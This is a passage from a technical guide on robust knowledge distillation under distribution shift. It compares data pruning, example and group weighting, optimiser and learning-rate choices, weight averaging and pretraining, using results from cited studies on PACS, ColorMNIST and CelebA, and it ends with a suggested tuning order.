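| None (vanilla) | 81.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 56.3 | 67.2 |
| Random quarter | 79.4 | 64.8 | 37.1 | 84.7 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| Lowest EL2N | 79.0 | 64.2 | 36.2 | 83.9 | 14.3 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| Lowest GraNd | 79.1 | 64.1 | 36.8 | 83.9 | 14.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 |

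All three rules lower the average, and random pruning lowers it least. Its advantage over the two difficulty scores is within the variation between seeds on PACS and CelebA-Blond but clear on DomainNet, where the standard deviations are at most 0.04 points. Choosing images by difficulty therefore brought no benefit here, and it requires training extra networks to compute the scores.

Zhang and colleagues consider pruning worthwhile because the student keeps more than 95% of its original performance. This standard is lenient, since a student on PACS could lose four points and still meet it. Removing a quarter of the images at random does not make the student more robust, but it shortens training and lowers performance by up to 1.7 points, which may be acceptable while a developer is trying out settings.

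They also conclude that pruning can beat augmentation under correlation shift. They base this on ColorMNIST, where the pruned students score between 14.0% and 14.7% and the best augmentation scores 13.7%. Using colour alone would give 10%, so all these students still rely almost entirely on it. Augmentation can do better than pruning on CelebA-Blond, the other dataset with correlation shift, where AutoAugment, RandAugment and all the mixing methods score above 85% and no pruned student does.

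### Why pruning a quarter of ColorMNIST changes so little

Colour matches the label in 85 of every 100 training images. Suppose a pruning rule removes 25 of those 100 images, and colour matches the label in all 25, which is the best case for weakening the shortcut. Colour then matches the label in 60 of the remaining 75 images, or 80%. If the rule ignores shape, the digit's shape still matches the label in 75% of them, so colour remains the better predictor. Reducing colour's match rate to 75% would require removing 40 of the original 100 images, all of them images where colour matches the label. Making colour useless as a predictor would require removing 70 such images.

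EL2N comes close to this best case. A network that relies on colour makes small errors on images whose colour fits the label and large errors on the rest, so nearly all the images with the lowest scores are ones whose colour fits. Random pruning leaves the agreement between colour and label at 85%. This difference could explain why EL2N and GraNd do slightly better than random pruning on ColorMNIST and nowhere else, though the gaps are too small to be sure.

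Pruning may achieve even less if the scoring network has also learned something about shape. The easiest images are then those in which colour and shape both match the label. Removing them leaves every image in which the two disagree, and colour still matches the label in 65% of those images.

### Pruning when a teacher is available

Ben Baruch, Botach and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning*, also found that random pruning is hard to beat when the student has a teacher. They trained the teacher on the full dataset and the student on part of it, usually with the same architecture for both. These are their results on familiar test data when the student trained on only a tenth of the images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable.

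| Dataset and measure | Images kept | No teacher (%) | With teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Random | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | Random | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | Highest EL2N | 62.5 | 82.5 |

The teacher helps most when the images are selected by EL2N, a difficulty score, but random selection still works better. Ben Baruch and colleagues found that many of the images ranked highest by another difficulty score were blurred or had debatable labels. A student trained almost entirely on such images learns from a poor sample of the data, and the teacher's soft labels only partly compensate. The selection rule made little difference when the student trained on at least half of CIFAR-100.

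On ImageNet, a student trained with a teacher on a random 70% of the images was 1.6 points more accurate than the same network trained without a teacher on all of them. ShiftKD shows a similar gain in the same comparison, although its results at first seem less favourable to pruning. On PACS, its student scores 79.4% with a random 75% of the images, against 76.0% for the undistilled network with all of them. The gain comes from the teacher, and pruning reduces it.

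The best balance between the teacher's outputs and the labels depends on how much data remains after pruning. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, chosen by difficulty, training on the teacher's outputs alone beat equal weighting by more than 8 points. With 70% of the data, equal weighting was better by more than a point. ShiftKD's students trained on pruned data might therefore have done slightly better with a different $\alpha$. When the student saw only a small share of the images, teachers larger than the student lowered its accuracy, and teachers smaller than the student sometimes raised it.

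*Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets* argues for keeping examples of medium difficulty, rather than a random subset or the hardest examples, because they describe a smoother boundary between classes. Hard examples lie near the boundary, and a large network can learn it in detail, but a small student cannot reproduce the teacher's features well enough to do the same.

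The main risk of pruning training data may not show up in average accuracy. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers, which do much worse on some classes than on others. Developers who prune should therefore check accuracy separately for each class and each known group.

### Removing the hardest examples instead

EL2N pruning removes easy examples. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) uses the same difficulty measure but removes the hardest ones instead. Its networks had no teacher, but the experiments show which training examples cause a network to learn a shortcut.

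In one experiment, a line was drawn through 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of that class, and the trained network was tested on images of another class with the same line. When the 100 images were the easiest in their class, the line had almost no effect on how the network classified the test images. When they were the hardest, the network misclassified nearly all the test images. This is probably because a network can classify an easy image without the line, so using the line does little to reduce the loss. For a hard image, the line may be the most useful feature available.

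A more realistic test used CelebA portraits to train a network to tell men from women. In the training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and the network misclassified many women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses largely corrected this, while removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help. Mulchandani and Kim got a similar improvement by removing the hardest examples of every class, without knowing who wore glasses.

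Removing the hardest examples works only when the shortcut is weak enough that examples with it are spread evenly between easy and hard. In ColorMNIST, the hardest images are the 15% whose colour contradicts the label. Removing the hardest quarter would delete all of them, and colour would then match the label in every remaining image. The phone app would have the same problem if nearly all the dogs were photographed indoors, because the hardest dog photographs would probably be the outdoor ones, which the student needs most.

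When a shortcut is strong, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels, which record whether each training example contains the shortcut. They remove hard examples only from the groups that contain it. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, where words like "not" are a shortcut for predicting that two sentences contradict each other, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%.

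The app's developers could check which case they are in by looking through the hundred hardest dog photographs. If most were taken outdoors, the developers should keep them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) likewise criticize the use of common example scores to select data that counters shortcuts when group labels are missing.

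### Weighting by how stable the teacher's answers are

A teacher offers another way to judge an example, which is to see whether its answer changes when irrelevant details do. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* uses this in a method for language models called invariance-weighted distillation. It has four steps:

1. **Paraphrase.** Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training input in up to five ways. The rewrites change features such as sentence structure, vocabulary or length but should leave the correct answer the same. "Kids were engaged in a sport" might become "Young people participated in athletic activity", which shares fewer words with the sentence it has to follow from. A filter discards rewrites that would change the answer.
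2. **Measure the variation.** The teacher answers the original and all the rewrites. The distance $D$ is the average disagreement over all pairs of its answers. For classification, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For answers in words, it is one minus the F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share.
3. **Compute a weight.** Each original and its rewrites receive the weight $w = \exp(-D/\tau)$. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 within each training batch.
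4. **Distil.** The student trains on every version of every input. The weight multiplies only the teacher term, so where the teacher is unstable the student depends more on the human label.

The $\tau$ in the third step controls how much the weights differ and is unrelated to the temperature that softens the teacher's probabilities. In a batch of two questions with $D = 0.05$ and $D = 0.5$, the rescaled weights are 1.22 and 0.78 when $\tau = 1$, and 1.98 and 0.02 when $\tau = 0.1$. With the smaller $\tau$, the teacher has almost no influence on the student for the second question.

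Anyone reimplementing the method should also check the weight on the teacher term. The paper sets it to 5 for DeBERTa students, but the printed loss weights the labels by one minus that number, or −4. Taken literally, this would train the student to get the labels wrong, so the code presumably uses a different formula.

### What the weights add to the paraphrases

The method combines paraphrasing with example weighting, and the paper separates their effects by also training students on the same paraphrases with equal weights. The clearest results are for question answering, where the student finds the answer in a passage. The students were trained on SQuAD-v2, which uses Wikipedia passages, and tested under distribution shift on NewsQA, which uses news articles, and Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches. All scores are F1, in percent.

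| Student | Training | SQuAD-v2, familiar | NewsQA, shifted | Natural Questions, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Vanilla | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| DeBERTa | Paraphrases, equal weights | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| DeBERTa | Paraphrases and weighting | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen | Vanilla | 75.5 | 16.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen | Paraphrases, equal weights | 48.0 | 19.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen | Paraphrases and weighting | 48.8 | 20.3 | 57.3 |

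The DeBERTa student gains 23.8 points on Natural Questions, and the paraphrases account for 23.7 of them. Some of that gain may come from more training, because every student made the same number of passes through its data and the paraphrased dataset is several times as large.

The paraphrases also lowered scores on familiar questions, by 19 points for the DeBERTa student and 27 for the Qwen student. The paper suggests that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. Alternatively, the students may have learned to answer too often. That would lower their scores on SQuAD-v2, which includes questions that the passage cannot answer, but might raise them on a test where nearly every question has an answer. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the totals. Until that is known, a developer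 should be wary of calling the result robustness.

Weighting beat equal weights on all 16 shifted tests, which covered four tasks. The average margin was 0.8 points for DeBERTa and 2.6 for Qwen. The largest gains came from sentiment analysis, which used a different distance and a lower $\tau$ to get better results. Without that task, the margins are 0.6 and 1.6 points.

The margins were small partly because the weights were nearly equal. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. With $\tau$ at its default of 1, the 5,000 examples of each task had an effective size of at least 4,748. For classification, the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 (ln 2), so no example's weight can be less than half of another's. The main experiments therefore provide little evidence about the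 effect of strong weighting.

A smaller experiment with 5,000 training examples and DeBERTa students varied $\tau$ directly. Setting $\tau$ to 30 makes the weights practically equal. SNLI is a test set with a distribution shift for the sentence-pair task.

| Test | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 | τ = 3 | τ = 10 | τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-v2, familiar (F1) | 47.6 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 45.4 |
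| NewsQA, shifted (F1) | 29.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| Natural Questions, shifted (F1) | 45.3 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| SNLI, shifted (accuracy) | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

Sharp weights add 9.8 points on Natural Questions and 7.6 on NewsQA, but subtract 2.4 on SNLI. Weighting may therefore be very useful for question answering, where the teacher's answers vary most, although the benefit is not apparent at the default setting. Scores on familiar data would be a poor guide to choosing $\tau$, because they differ across values of $\tau$ by little more than they do between seeds.

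### What the theorem leaves out

The paper also proves that weighting reduces the influence of shortcuts on the student's training. It splits the teacher's answer to version $k$ of an input into two parts:

$$p_T(x^{(k)}) = \pi + s^{(k)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher's average answer over all versions and $s^{(k)}$ is the deviation from it. The proof treats $\pi$ as the causal part and $s^{(k)}$ as the effect of shortcuts. Inputs with large deviations have a large $D$ and so get less weight, which lowers the average size of the shortcut part in the student's gradient.

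The deviations average zero by construction, so the theorem covers shortcuts that push the teacher's answer in different directions as the wording changes. It explicitly excludes systematic dataset bias, as stated in the paper. Suppose a teacher that classifies film reviews treats any mention of a certain director as negative. If every paraphrase keeps the director's name, the teacher gives the same biased answer each time, so $D$ is zero and the example gets full weight. An image version of the method would fail in the same way on ColorMNIST if the altered images kept their colours. The method can detect a shortcut only if the rewrites disturb it, so someone must already have thought of that shortcut, at least in general terms.

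The proof also assumes that the teacher's instability is unrelated to how far the student still is from the teacher. This may well be false, because hard inputs probably make both networks unreliable. The weighting would then partly be a mild form of pruning hard examples, and would risk reducing the weight of rare examples that contradict a shortcut. The paper proposes checking the correlation between $D$ and the student's loss, which a developer could do with numbers that training already produces.

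### Raising the weight of small groups

If developers know which group each example belongs to, they can set the weights by group. In the training data of CelebA-Blond, for example, blond women outnumber the 1,386 blond men by 16.5 to 1, so blond men contribute only 3% of the terms in the average loss. Counting each blond man 16.5 times as much as each blond woman, and each non-blond woman 16.5 times as much as each non-blond man, gives the four groups equal total weight, so gender no longer predicts hair colour in the weighted data. Pruning the larger groups could achieve the same balance, but it would leave only 5,544 of the 48,532 images.

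GroupDRO, one of the algorithms that Ye and colleagues tested, adjusts the weights during training. It aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\; \max_g\; R_g(f)$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of network $f$ on group $g$. After each step, groups with a high loss gain weight. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) adds group weights of this kind to the vanilla distillation loss, and reports better worst-group accuracy than vanilla distillation on Waterbirds and on heart scans. The method is for cases where the same groups occur in training and use but in different proportions.

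Weighting is the natural remedy for changes in how common each style is, which the formulas for diversity and correlation shift miss, but it cannot add variety that the training data lacks. With 9,900 photographs and 100 sketches, giving each sketch a weight of 99 makes the total weight of the two styles equal, but the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 396, and the student may memorise the 100 sketches.

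Weighting the student's loss matters even if the teacher is already free of the shortcut. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) distilled debiased teachers on biased data, and the vanilla student often had lower worst-group accuracy than a small debiased model trained without a teacher. Using several teachers may not help either. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024), distilling an ensemble widened the differences between groups, and the proposed remedy weights the teachers using a model deliberately trained to learn the shortcut.

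Developers often lack group labels. In that case they can use JTT, which trains one network, treats the examples that network gets wrong as those without the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second training run. In Mulchandani and Kim's comparison, which involves no distillation, JTT and GroupDRO reach nearly the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (86.7% and 86.0%). On MultiNLI, JTT reaches 72.6%, about five points below GroupDRO, which uses group labels (77.7%). *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025) describes a version for distillation that attaches extra classifiers to the student's intermediate layers and uses their uncertainty about each example to weight both the teacher term and the label term.

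### Rare classes and classes the teacher neglects

Rare classes are easier to handle than hidden groups because the ordinary labels identify them. A teacher that has seen few examples of a class tends to give it too little probability, and a student that imitates the teacher can do even worse on it, as *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) explains. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) applies the worst-case objective to classes instead of groups when training the teacher, the student or both. Some of its students had better worst-class performance than their teachers.

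The distillation loss causes part of the problem. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) groups classes into common, medium and rare, and splits the divergence between teacher and student into one comparison between the groups and one within each group. The standard loss multiplies each within-group comparison by the teacher's total probability for that group. If the teacher gives 90% to the common classes and 2% to the rare ones, errors among the common classes weigh 45 times as much in the loss as errors among the rare ones. The paper replaces these factors with one constant, much as decoupled distillation does after separating the true class from the wrong ones.

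A teacher can assign some classes less total probability over the training set than others, even when all classes are equally common. In *Respecting Transfer Gap in Knowledge Distillation*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ranked the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by this total and measured how much vanilla distillation improved the student on each quarter of the ranking. The table shows their results averaged over four teacher-student pairs.

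| Classes, by the teacher's total probability | Gain from vanilla distillation (points) |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 5.1 |
| 26–50 | 4.4 |
| 51–75 | 2.8 |
| 76–100 | 0.9 |

Their remedy, inverse probability weighting distillation, raises the weight of examples that distillation serves badly. It works as follows:

1. Give the student a second output layer, which learns only from the labels. The main output layer learns from the labels and the teacher.
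2. For each training image, compute the cross-entropy of both outputs with the true label, after rescaling the logits so that neither output is systematically more confident. Call the results $H_{\text{kd}}$ for the main output and $H_{\text{cls}}$ for the second.
3. Multiply the image's teacher term by $w = 1 + H_{\text{kd}}/H_{\text{cls}}$, and leave its label term unchanged.
4. Discard the second output layer after training.

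If the main output gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and the second output gives 0.8, the cross-entropies are 0.69 and 0.22, and the weight is 4.1. If the probabilities are swapped, the weight is 1.3. If both outputs give "dog" the same probability, the weight is 2.

The method needs no group labels, and Niu and colleagues report that it is effective on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But they assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the weights would probably do little to reduce reliance on a shortcut. On ColorMNIST, both outputs would rely on colour and make similar errors on images whose colour suggests the wrong label. Those images would then keep a weight close to 2, like the rest.

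## Choosing the optimiser, learning rate and starting weights

After the phone app's developers choose a teacher, a loss and a set of images, they still have to decide how to run the training. In ShiftKD, switching to a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into new weights) reduced a ResNet-18 student's accuracy on shifted PACS data by 19.5 points. None of the distillation losses or augmentations that Zhang and colleagues tried with that student reduced accuracy as much.

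### SGD, Adam and the learning rate

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves each weight $w$ a short way against it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Most developers add momentum. Each step then includes a fraction, usually 0.9, of the previous step, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign picks up speed. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for its recent gradients and $s$ for their squares:

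$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when they cover few gradients.)

The division largely cancels the size of the gradient. If a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001, it moves by these amounts at each step:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|
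| SGD | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adam | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Many weights in a ResNet are only a few hundredths in size, so Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 could overwrite the pretrained values within a few steps. Real gradients are noisy, which makes Adam's steps smaller than in the table, but switching from SGD to Adam usually still requires a much lower learning rate.

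SGD is also sensitive to the scale of the loss. If a student learns only from the teacher's outputs at temperature 4, leaving out the factor $\tau^2$ makes every SGD step sixteen times smaller but changes almost nothing with Adam.

### The collapse in ShiftKD

Zhang and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on PACS, then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the student's accuracy on each unseen domain, in percent.

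| Setting | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, pretrained student | 81.5 | 78.1 | 95.4 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Adam, pretrained student | 51.7 | 62.9 | 70.7 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| SGD, no pretraining | 33.6 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 27.4 | 38.2 |

The student trained with Adam scores 14 points below the undistilled network's 76.0%. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues only speculated that Adam overfits more when the data shift. In the revised version, they explain the result in terms of flat and sharp minima. A minimum is a set of weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises steeply.

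Sharpness could matter under shift because new data move the minimum of the loss, and the same move adds more loss when the minimum is sharp. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $w$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$ in training, and the shifted data move its minimum by 0.2 without changing $k$. The trained weight is then 0.2 away from the best one, which adds 0.02 to the loss if the minimum is flat ($k=1$) and 2 if it is sharp ($k=100$).

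According to Zhang and colleagues, the randomness of SGD lets it escape poor solutions and settle in flat minima, while Adam converges to sharp ones. They support this with plots of the loss around each solution. They also report that Adam reached decent training loss and accuracy on familiar validation images, but its accuracy on the test domain fluctuated severely.

This account has two weaknesses. Adam also uses random batches, so randomness alone does not distinguish it from SGD. More importantly, neither version of the paper gives the learning rate for either optimiser, nor does the first version's supplement. Zhang and colleagues say they held all other variables constant in these experiments. If that included the learning rate, the rate probably suited SGD and was far too high for Adam.

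The other evidence is consistent with too high a learning rate, which could have destroyed many of the Adam student's pretrained features. The student could then have relearned enough to classify familiar images but not new styles. Its average is almost halfway between those of the pretrained and unpretrained SGD students, as expected if it had lost part of the benefit of pretraining.

### Adam at a low learning rate

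Berezovskiy and Morozov also distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on PACS, and they used Adam throughout. With a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of 64 images and 50,000 steps, their student reached 85.9%. This is 24 points above ShiftKD's Adam student and nearly 5 above its SGD student. Several other differences prevent a direct comparison:

- Their teacher scored 89.4%, against 82.6% for ShiftKD's.
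- They distilled for ten times as many steps as they had trained the teacher, following earlier advice that distillation benefits from long training.
- They used aggressive random crops. ShiftKD's main student apparently had no augmentation, and crops and flips were worth 2.1 points there.
- Their ResNet-50 started from a newer set of ImageNet weights, to which they attribute its improvement over earlier results.
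- Their student learned from the teacher's outputs alone, at a temperature of 5, without labels.

The result therefore shows only that Adam does not by itself cause the collapse, not that Adam is better than SGD. Even their undistilled ResNet-18, trained for only 5,000 steps, reached 83.0% with Adam at the same learning rate. An unsuitable learning rate is the most likely explanation for ShiftKD's 61.6%, and repeating that experiment with Adam at several learning rates would test this.

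SGD works well at a much higher learning rate. Zhou and colleagues distilled their tiny students using SGD with momentum and a starting learning rate of 0.01, which is 200 times Berezovskiy and Morozov's. They lowered it along a cosine curve over up to 100 epochs, or 5,000 steps with 1,600 training images in batches of 32.

### Optimisers compared after tuning

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made a much fairer comparison, though without distillation. They trained over 20,000 models with five optimisers and tuned each optimiser separately. Their search covered $\epsilon$ as well as the learning rate. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{s}$, the divisor is practically constant and Adam turns into SGD with momentum, so they kept $\epsilon$ small enough to keep Adam adaptive.

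These are the best scores on shifted data for the two most relevant optimisers. The Backgrounds Challenge uses test images with replaced backgrounds. In CivilComments, a model has to recognise toxic online comments about different demographic groups.

| Dataset | Network | SGD with momentum (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
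| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 58.5 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| ColorMNIST | Four-layer network | 34.2 | 73.9 |

On PACS the difference is 0.3 points, compared with 19.5 in ShiftKD. A non-adaptive optimiser (SGD, with or without some form of momentum) scored best on 10 of the 12 tasks. Naganuma and colleagues chose these models using test-domain data, so the scores are higher than a developer could expect. When they compared models with similarly high accuracy on familiar data, SGD with momentum still beat Adam on 11 of the 12 tasks. SGD therefore seems to have a real advantage under shift, but it is mostly small on the photographs and drawings.

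On ColorMNIST the ranking reverses, and the adaptive optimisers beat SGD. Naganuma and colleagues explain that SGD learned the colour shortcut, while the adaptive optimisers memorised the training set, which happened to help once the colours reversed. Choosing models on test data probably also contributed. RMSProp, a relative of Adam, scored 89.3%, which is more than a classifier that used only shape could achieve and close to the 90% that a network would get by reading the colours backwards. This result is not a good reason to choose Adam for a dataset with shortcuts.

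### Do flatter minima cope better with shifted data?

The idea that flat minima generalise better has a long history. One argument is that each weight at a flat minimum takes fewer digits to describe, so the solution is simpler. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison from 2020 in which measures of sharpness correlated better with performance on new data than other candidate measures did.

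However, *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that a network's sharpness depends partly on its parameterisation. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. But with a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to $b$ is proportional to $a^2$, so the loss is a hundred times sharper in that direction for the second version. Two optimisers can easily produce weights of different sizes, so plots of the loss can mislead unless they correct for this. Zhang and colleagues describe no such correction.

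Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used two measures designed to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling. They trained ResNets and other image classifiers with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM finds a nearby set of weights with a higher loss and uses the gradient there, which should favour flat minima. For each of ten seeds, every version started from the same weights and was trained on the data in the same order.

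Networks trained with these techniques, including SAM, often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them. They were also often more accurate on familiar images and on images altered by noise, compression or changes in contrast. This is direct evidence against treating flatness as a sign of robustness, although adding noise to photographs is a much milder shift than moving from photographs to drawings.

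A simpler experiment suggests that sharpness can be harmless because it may reflect a demanding task, not always a poor solution. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed, because the boundary between the rings had to be more precise.

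In the same study, however, among networks trained without any of the extra techniques, those with flatter minima had a smaller drop in performance from training to test data. Flatness may therefore be informative when comparing otherwise similar runs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce, which could matter for PACS because it has fewer than 10,000 images.

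The sharp minimum that ShiftKD reports under Adam could have contributed to the low accuracy, or a high learning rate could have produced both. Telling these explanations apart would require Adam runs that differ in sharpness but perform equally well on familiar data.

### Averaging the student's weights

Flat minima also motivated weight averaging, a more useful technique. Late in training, random batches keep moving the weights around a minimum. If a weight's best value is 0 and it alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ is 0.045 at both values but 0 at their average. Weight averaging does this for every weight in the network, using values from one training run. The result is a single network, so the finished student is no larger or slower, unlike an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks.

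The methods differ in which weights they include:

- **SWAD** checks the validation loss at regular intervals, which Berezovskiy and Morozov set to 100 steps. With their settings it starts averaging once the loss has stopped improving for three checks, and stops once the loss has been more than 30% above its starting level for six.
- **SMA** starts at a fixed early step and measures the validation accuracy of the averaged network. It keeps the average that scores highest.
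- **Weight-averaged knowledge distillation (WAKD)**, which Berezovskiy and Morozov introduced, averages the weights after every step except those in the first 10% of training. It needs no validation data.

They noticed that SWAD usually continued averaging until near the end of distillation, which made its stopping rule largely unnecessary. In their experiments, WAKD averaged the weights from step 5,000 to step 50,000. The computer doesn't have to store 45,000 networks, because it can update a running average after each step:

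$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \bar{w} + \frac{w - \bar{w}}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of sets of weights already in the average $\bar{w}$. This requires memory for one extra copy of the student.

The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains. DeiT-Tiny learned from a DeiT-Small teacher. Each student's distilled versions come from the same training runs, so they differ only in how the final weights were chosen.

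| Network | ResNet, PACS (%) | ResNet, OfficeHome (%) | DeiT, PACS (%) | DeiT, OfficeHome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled, with SWAD | 83.0 | 61.9 | 85.2 | 66.2 |
| Distilled, best single checkpoint | 85.9 | 65.8 | 85.7 | 69.2 |
| Distilled, SWAD | 86.7 | 66.6 | 87.6 | 70.5 |
| Distilled, SMA | 86.2 | 66.6 | 87.4 | 70.3 |
| Distilled, WAKD | 86.6 | 66.7 | 87.6 | 70.5 |
| Teacher | 89.4 | 73.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |

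WAKD scores about 0.8 points higher than the best single checkpoint for the ResNets and 1.6 points higher for the DeiTs. It performs as well as SWAD with less work. The benefit varies by style, which matters for the phone app. On sketches, WAKD raised the DeiT student from 80.1% to 83.1% but lowered the ResNet student from 82.8% to 82.1%.

These results are less informative about the benefit of distillation itself, because the undistilled networks trained for 5,000 steps, a tenth as long as the distilled ones, and with milder crops. Those differences may explain some of the apparent gain. On PACS, the DeiT student's single checkpoint beat the undistilled network by only 0.5 points, although the undistilled network had the advantage of averaging. A fair baseline would use the same crops, averaging method and number of steps as the student.

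Berezovskiy and Morozov leave open whether averaging helps because it finds flatter minima. Even if it does, flatness added at most a couple of points on average in their experiments, far too little to explain ShiftKD's collapse.

### What pretraining may already have taught the student

Without pretraining, ShiftKD's student scored 43 points lower. PACS is too small for a ResNet-18 to learn good visual features from random weights, and imitating a teacher on the same few thousand images did not make up for this. The drop may overstate the value of pretraining, because a network with random weights usually needs longer training and often a higher learning rate, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention using either.

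Part of the benefit of pretraining may come from overlap between ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and the "unseen" domain. If so, pretraining should help most on photographs and least on sketches.

Whether ShiftKD's results fit this prediction depends on how one measures help. In percentage points, pretraining adds most on art (47.9), followed by photographs (44.1), sketches (42.0) and cartoons (37.5). But the student was already so accurate on photographs that it had little room for a larger gain. The share of errors that pretraining removes gives a different order:

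| Unseen domain | Errors without pretraining (%) | Errors with pretraining (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 48.7 | 4.6 | 91 |
| Art | 66.4 | 18.5 | 72 |
| Cartoons | 59.4 | 21.9 | 63 |
| Sketches | 72.6 | 30.6 | 58 |

This order matches how closely each style resembles a photograph, as the overlap explanation predicts. The evidence is only indirect, because photographs are also the easiest domain without pretraining. The large benefit on sketches shows that pretraining also provides features useful well beyond photographs.

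The phone app benefits if its model has seen similar images before, but this makes the test harder to interpret. The developers should give the score on sketches more weight than the 95% on "unseen" photographs. If they start from weights trained on web images, which probably include many drawings, even the score on sketches may overstate how well the model handles an unusual style.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that pretraining helps less under correlation shift. This is plausible, since pretrained object features do not make a shortcut less predictive of the training labels. But they removed pretraining only on PACS, so their experiments do not test this claim.

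### A tuning order

The developers can tune the training in the following order, using familiar validation images and the labelled drawings they set aside for choosing a teacher.

1. **Starting weights.** Load pretrained weights and confirm that the code has actually used them. If it hasn't, the student will usually do badly on familiar photographs as well as on drawings.
2. **Learning rate.** Reasonable starting points are 0.01 for SGD with momentum and 0.00005 for Adam, with trials at about three times and a third of each. If the rate is too high, the training loss may jump early on, or accuracy on drawings may swing between checkpoints while accuracy on photographs looks fine. If it is too low, the loss falls smoothly but is still falling when training ends. The developers should repeat this step whenever they change the optimiser, the batch size or the scale of the loss.
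3. **Training length.** Double the number of steps and see whether the student improves. If it does, the first run was too short. The undistilled baseline needs the same treatment, and a distillation gain that shrinks when the baseline trains longer was partly a gain from training time.
4. **Weight averaging.** Average everything after the first 10% of steps and compare the result with the best single checkpoint. If the average is worse, it may include weights from before the student had settled, and a later start should help.
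5. **Optimiser.** Compare SGD and Adam only after tuning the learning rate for each. On images, a gap of 20 points between them most likely means that one of them still has the wrong learning rate.

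## Measuring whether the student is reliable

The phone app's developers now have several candidate students and need to know which one recognises drawings best and how far to trust its stated confidence. They can't tell either from a single average accuracy. Two students with the same average may fail on different images, and one training method can score 10% or 65% on ColorMNIST, depending on how researchers choose which of its networks to test.

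### Averages over unlike tests

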